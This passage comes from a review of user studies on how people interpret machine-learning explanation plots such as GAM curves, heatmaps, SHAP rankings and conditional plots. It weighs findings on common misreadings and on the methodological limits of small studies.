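In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 adults from the Vancouver area with no technical knowledge of machine learning. In four tasks, participants imagined using an AI system to price their house, check their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car, or study birds for an exam. A researcher showed them paper cards with twelve kinds of information about the system, including a bar chart of feature importance, a curve for one feature and a heatmap for two. The researcher explained the cards and answered questions. Participants then chose and ranked the cards that would help most with a particular purpose, such as deciding whether to trust a prediction.

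Many participants used the curves to work out how changing a feature would change the model's output, especially when they wanted a better outcome for themselves. One person saw from the exercise curve that a little more exercise would lower the risk of diabetes a lot, but added that this wouldn't help someone on the flat part of the curve. Another wanted curves for gender, age and ethnicity to check the system for bias.

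When the person who had studied the exercise curve used the bar chart, they said they would change what they ate instead of going to the gym, because body weight had a larger bar than exercise. Most of the participants Collaris and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they tried to predict a change from a chart without curves.

One participant objected to the curve for house size, since a small new house can cost more than a large old one. A GAM could handle this example by adding one contribution for size and another for age, although Jin and colleagues treat the objection as a complaint about missing interactions. As a remedy, the participant wanted the curve to assume that all other features were about the same as those of their own house. A conditional plot partly does this, because it shows a curve for the region containing the reader's case, but only a few features define that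 region.

Jin and colleagues report that only a few participants could interpret the heatmap correctly, but they don't say how many or how they judged correctness. One participant who understood it looked up an age and a body weight and saw that the risk was high. That requires reading only one cell, while predicting a change in the model's output requires comparing at least two.

These heatmaps were also simpler than a GA2M's. Each showed the combined effect of two features on the outcome, so readers didn't have to add values from other plots.

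The result is consistent with the low scores for heatmaps in the experiment by Gkolemis and colleagues. But it is unclear whether Jin and colleagues judged people's readings before or after explaining the card. A short tutorial might be enough if people misread the heatmap only at first sight, but if most still misread it after a personal explanation, the format has a serious problem.

### Adding one condition at a time

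*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool for exploring a single prediction, which is the closest thing to a conditional plot in these studies. Its running example is again the bike data. For a winter weekend, the tool first draws the average prediction at each hour over all records. When the user adds the weekend as a condition, it draws a second curve from weekend records only, and the commuter peaks disappear. Adding winter produces a third curve from records that are similar in both respects. The tool keeps the overall curve visible in grey and also shows the latest curve and the one before it.

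A FINCH curve differs from a CALM curve in three ways that affect the reader. Its height is an average prediction instead of a contribution. Its subset contains at least 50 similar records and has no sharp boundary. And the software picks the subset that matches the case at hand, so the user can't choose the wrong curve, one of the main risks with a conditional plot.

Five people with experience in machine learning tried the tool. All five already knew SHAP, and four knew partial dependence plots. The researchers guided them through the tool's functions with the bike data, then had them answer questions about a diabetes dataset on their own while thinking aloud. All five quickly understood a subset based on one feature. Some took longer to understand what happened when they added more features, but with some help they all understood it.

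This is encouraging for conditional plots with two curves, and a little less so for plots with four or eight, where each region combines several conditions. One participant asked for a written description of the current subset, which a conditional plot's labels would provide. Another pointed out that loosely defined subsets could be a problem for people who want specific values.

All five struggled with an optional view that separates the effect of a newly added feature into two parts. If $h$ is the hour, the view splits the new curve like this:

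$$\text{new curve}(h) = \text{previous curve}(h) + a + g(h)$$

The constant $a$ is the new feature's overall effect, such as the general drop in rentals in winter. The remainder $g(h)$ is the interaction. In the bike example, winter lowers rentals by more than this general drop in the morning and by slightly less in the evening. FINCH draws the previous curve shifted by $a$ as a dotted line, and the gap between that line and the new curve is the interaction. Three of the five users eventually felt they understood it.

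A GA2M's grids hold similar remainders. FINCH shows the interaction as a vertical gap between two lines, so the experts' difficulty with it can't be due to colour, which people read less precisely than height. The idea of a remainder may itself be difficult, in which case printing the numbers in a heatmap's cells would leave many readers just as confused. A conditional plot avoids this difficulty because the reader never has to separate an interaction from the rest of the feature's contribution.

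A study of five people using an unfamiliar tool isn't conclusive, and Kleinau and colleagues suggest that a longer tutorial might help. The word "uncertainty" also confused their participants. The tool used it for the spread of predictions around the average, but one person thought it meant that the model was unsure of its prediction. This makes it more likely that the word "uncertain" in the instructions for conditional plots would also mislead readers.

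### What data scientists think the height means

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019, *Gamut*) watched 12 data scientists at Microsoft explore GAMs with an interactive tool that showed the curves, a waterfall chart of the contributions to one prediction, and a table of the data. Moving the pointer along a curve showed how the prediction would change if the feature took another value. After a tutorial on diamond prices, each participant explored two models of their choice, guided by about ten questions per model.

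Every participant answered the questions successfully, although none had used the tool before and half had only a year's experience with machine learning. But Hohman and colleagues don't report scores for individual questions, and the software also helped participants, for example by displaying the exact contribution when they pointed at a bar in the waterfall chart. Their result shows that data scientists can get answers about a GAM from a good interface, but it doesn't establish whether they can read its curves unaided.

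Some participants initially thought the waterfall chart described the whole model, but this confusion had gone by the end of the 90-minute session. Participants were also eager to find reasons for what a chart showed without first asking whether it was right, a habit that is harder to fix with practice. The people who edited abrupt steps in medical and loan models were more critical, possibly because their job was to look for faults.

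Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested this habit by planting faults in a dataset about income. They changed the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average age, which produced a spike there much like the one at 332 in the intensive-care data. Eleven data scientists then worked through questions about a model of the data, six with GAM plots and five with SHAP plots.

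Four of the eleven participants noticed something odd about age, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues covered by the questions, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence, didn't know why, and decided that it made sense. This person read the curve correctly but mistakenly took it as evidence that the pattern was real. Questions about feature contributions or changes in the model's output would not have revealed that mistake.

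Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Among other things, they asked people to describe the axis that shows the score, meaning the contribution or importance of a feature. The answers fell into four groups:

| Description of the score axis | Plot of one feature | Chart for one prediction | Chart for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
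| Partly accurate | 7.5% | 16.4% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 43% | 23.4% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 47.6% | 54.6% | 48% |

The people who misunderstood the score often thought it was the model's prediction or the actual outcome. On the bike model's plot, someone who believed this would read the hour's contribution of +246 at 8 am on a working day as a forecast of 246 rentals. They would answer a contribution question with the right number but misunderstand what it meant. A conditional plot has the same vertical axis as a GAM curve, so its readers could easily make the same mistake.

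The percentages pool GAM and SHAP plots, so they don't show how many GAM users made mistakes. They also can't be shares of all 197 people, since three people would be 1.5% and four would be 2.0%. Describing an axis in writing is a demanding test, and someone who only copied the title "Score" may have understood more than they wrote. Even so, nearly half gave a wrong description, despite having a tutorial to consult.

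People who used GAM plots answered multiple-choice questions about the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP plots, and reported less mental effort. This favours GAM curves over scatter plots of Shapley values, but the comparison covered whole sets of charts from two software packages, not just the single-feature plots.

### More explanations, less certainty

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied how people respond to several summaries of the same model. They interviewed seven machine learning developers who had used tools for summarizing models before. Each developer first saw a standard bar chart that ranks features by the average size of their Shapley values, and described what the model had learned. The developers then reconsidered their answers after seeing three more rankings, based on the full range of each feature's Shapley values, the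 range without extremes, and how often the feature was among the three most influential for a prediction.

The rankings could differ sharply. In a model of income, capital gains ranked third by average size but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a much smaller average but made the top three for 34%. An average can hide that a feature strongly affects the predictions for a few people and barely affects the rest, just as a single curve for the hour hides the difference between working days and days off.

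After seeing all four rankings, the developers became less certain that they understood the model. One said they no longer knew which chart to trust. The disagreements prompted others to investigate. One traced the high rank of capital gains to outliers, and another found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a data error.

Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this loss of confidence because they thought the usual chart made people too sure of themselves. They may be right, but they didn't score the developers' answers, so the study can't show that losing confidence made those answers more accurate. Everyone also saw the single ranking first. When a researcher repeats a question after showing new material, people may become less certain only because they take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

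The developers had detailed plots of every feature alongside the first ranking, but they still based their descriptions mostly on the few features at the top. They noticed the variation only when a simple chart made it obvious. Readers of a conditional plot may likewise focus on the curves and neglect the dotted lines. The developers also worried about how long it would take to compare charts, and reading a CALM with eight curves for each of several features would be similarly time-consuming.

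### How far to trust what people say and do in a session

Small studies can find many of the mistakes users make, but they give only rough estimates of how common those mistakes are. If one user in four makes a certain mistake, there is a 76% chance that at least one of five participants will make it, and a 97% chance with twelve. But when all five participants struggle, as they did with FINCH's interaction view, the share of similar users who would struggle could still be as low as about half. The studies of data scientists are also not fully independent, because Rich Caruana and other Microsoft researchers worked on Gamut, the income study and the study of rankings.

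FINCH's participants understood curves with several conditions after some help from the researcher, which shows that experts can learn to read them. In controlled experiments, people usually have only written instructions, so those who fail may succeed once someone explains the plot. The experiments are therefore more relevant to a designer who plans to publish a plot without anyone to explain it.

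Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later tested some of the impressions from these sessions in an experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They randomly assigned 119 machine learning practitioners to five groups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about a model of the income data. Of the three groups relevant here, one had no ready-made explanations and had to write or find code for them, another had GAM plots, and the third had an interactive dashboard built on the same GAM.

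| Group | Time (minutes) | Mental effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| Interactive dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |

People with GAM plots found the work easier and finished in a fifth of the time, but they got fewer answers right than the group without ready-made explanations. This fits the earlier observed sessions, where people accepted the first reasonable story that a chart suggested. The result doesn't show that curves are worse than no explanation, because the comparison group worked with a different model and used about three of the five available hints, some of which contained charts or code for them. Only one of the five questions was about the curve of a single feature, so the 44% doesn't measure how well people read curves.

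People's enthusiasm for interaction is weak evidence that it improves their answers. Gamut's participants relied on interaction so heavily that they couldn't imagine answering the questions without it, and FINCH's participants kept changing feature values to see how the prediction changed. But practitioners with the dashboard did no better than those with static plots, and they reported more effort. A simpler tool might have done better, since the dashboard had many more controls than Gamut and some people found the interactive tools burdensome.

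Ease-of-use ratings are also an unreliable guide to whether people can read these plots. FINCH scored 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as excellent, although all five people who rated it had struggled with its interaction view. They were rating the whole tool, and people can like a tool overall yet fail to use the part that matters most for a given question.

Confidence is a somewhat better guide when people are asked about their own understanding. In the 2020 survey, people who felt surer that they understood the charts answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The correlation was 0.49, so confidence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Some of the link may come from differences between the tools, since the GAM users were both more confident and more accurate. Confidence that the explanations or the model were reasonable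 had no comparably strong link with accuracy.

For half the people in the survey, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the importance charts so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people had less confidence in the model than the others but considered it just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it. People who read the charts more accurately were more reluctant to deploy it, so a plot that people read well may make them trust a model less.

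Researchers running sessions with conditional plots could avoid much of this ambiguity if they waited to help until the participant had answered. They could ask for the hour's contribution at 8 am on a Saturday, record the answer, and only then ask which curve the participant had used and what its height meant. If someone answered −122 and called it the predicted number of rentals, the researcher would know that they had read the right curve correctly but still needed to learn that its height is the hour's contribution to the prediction.
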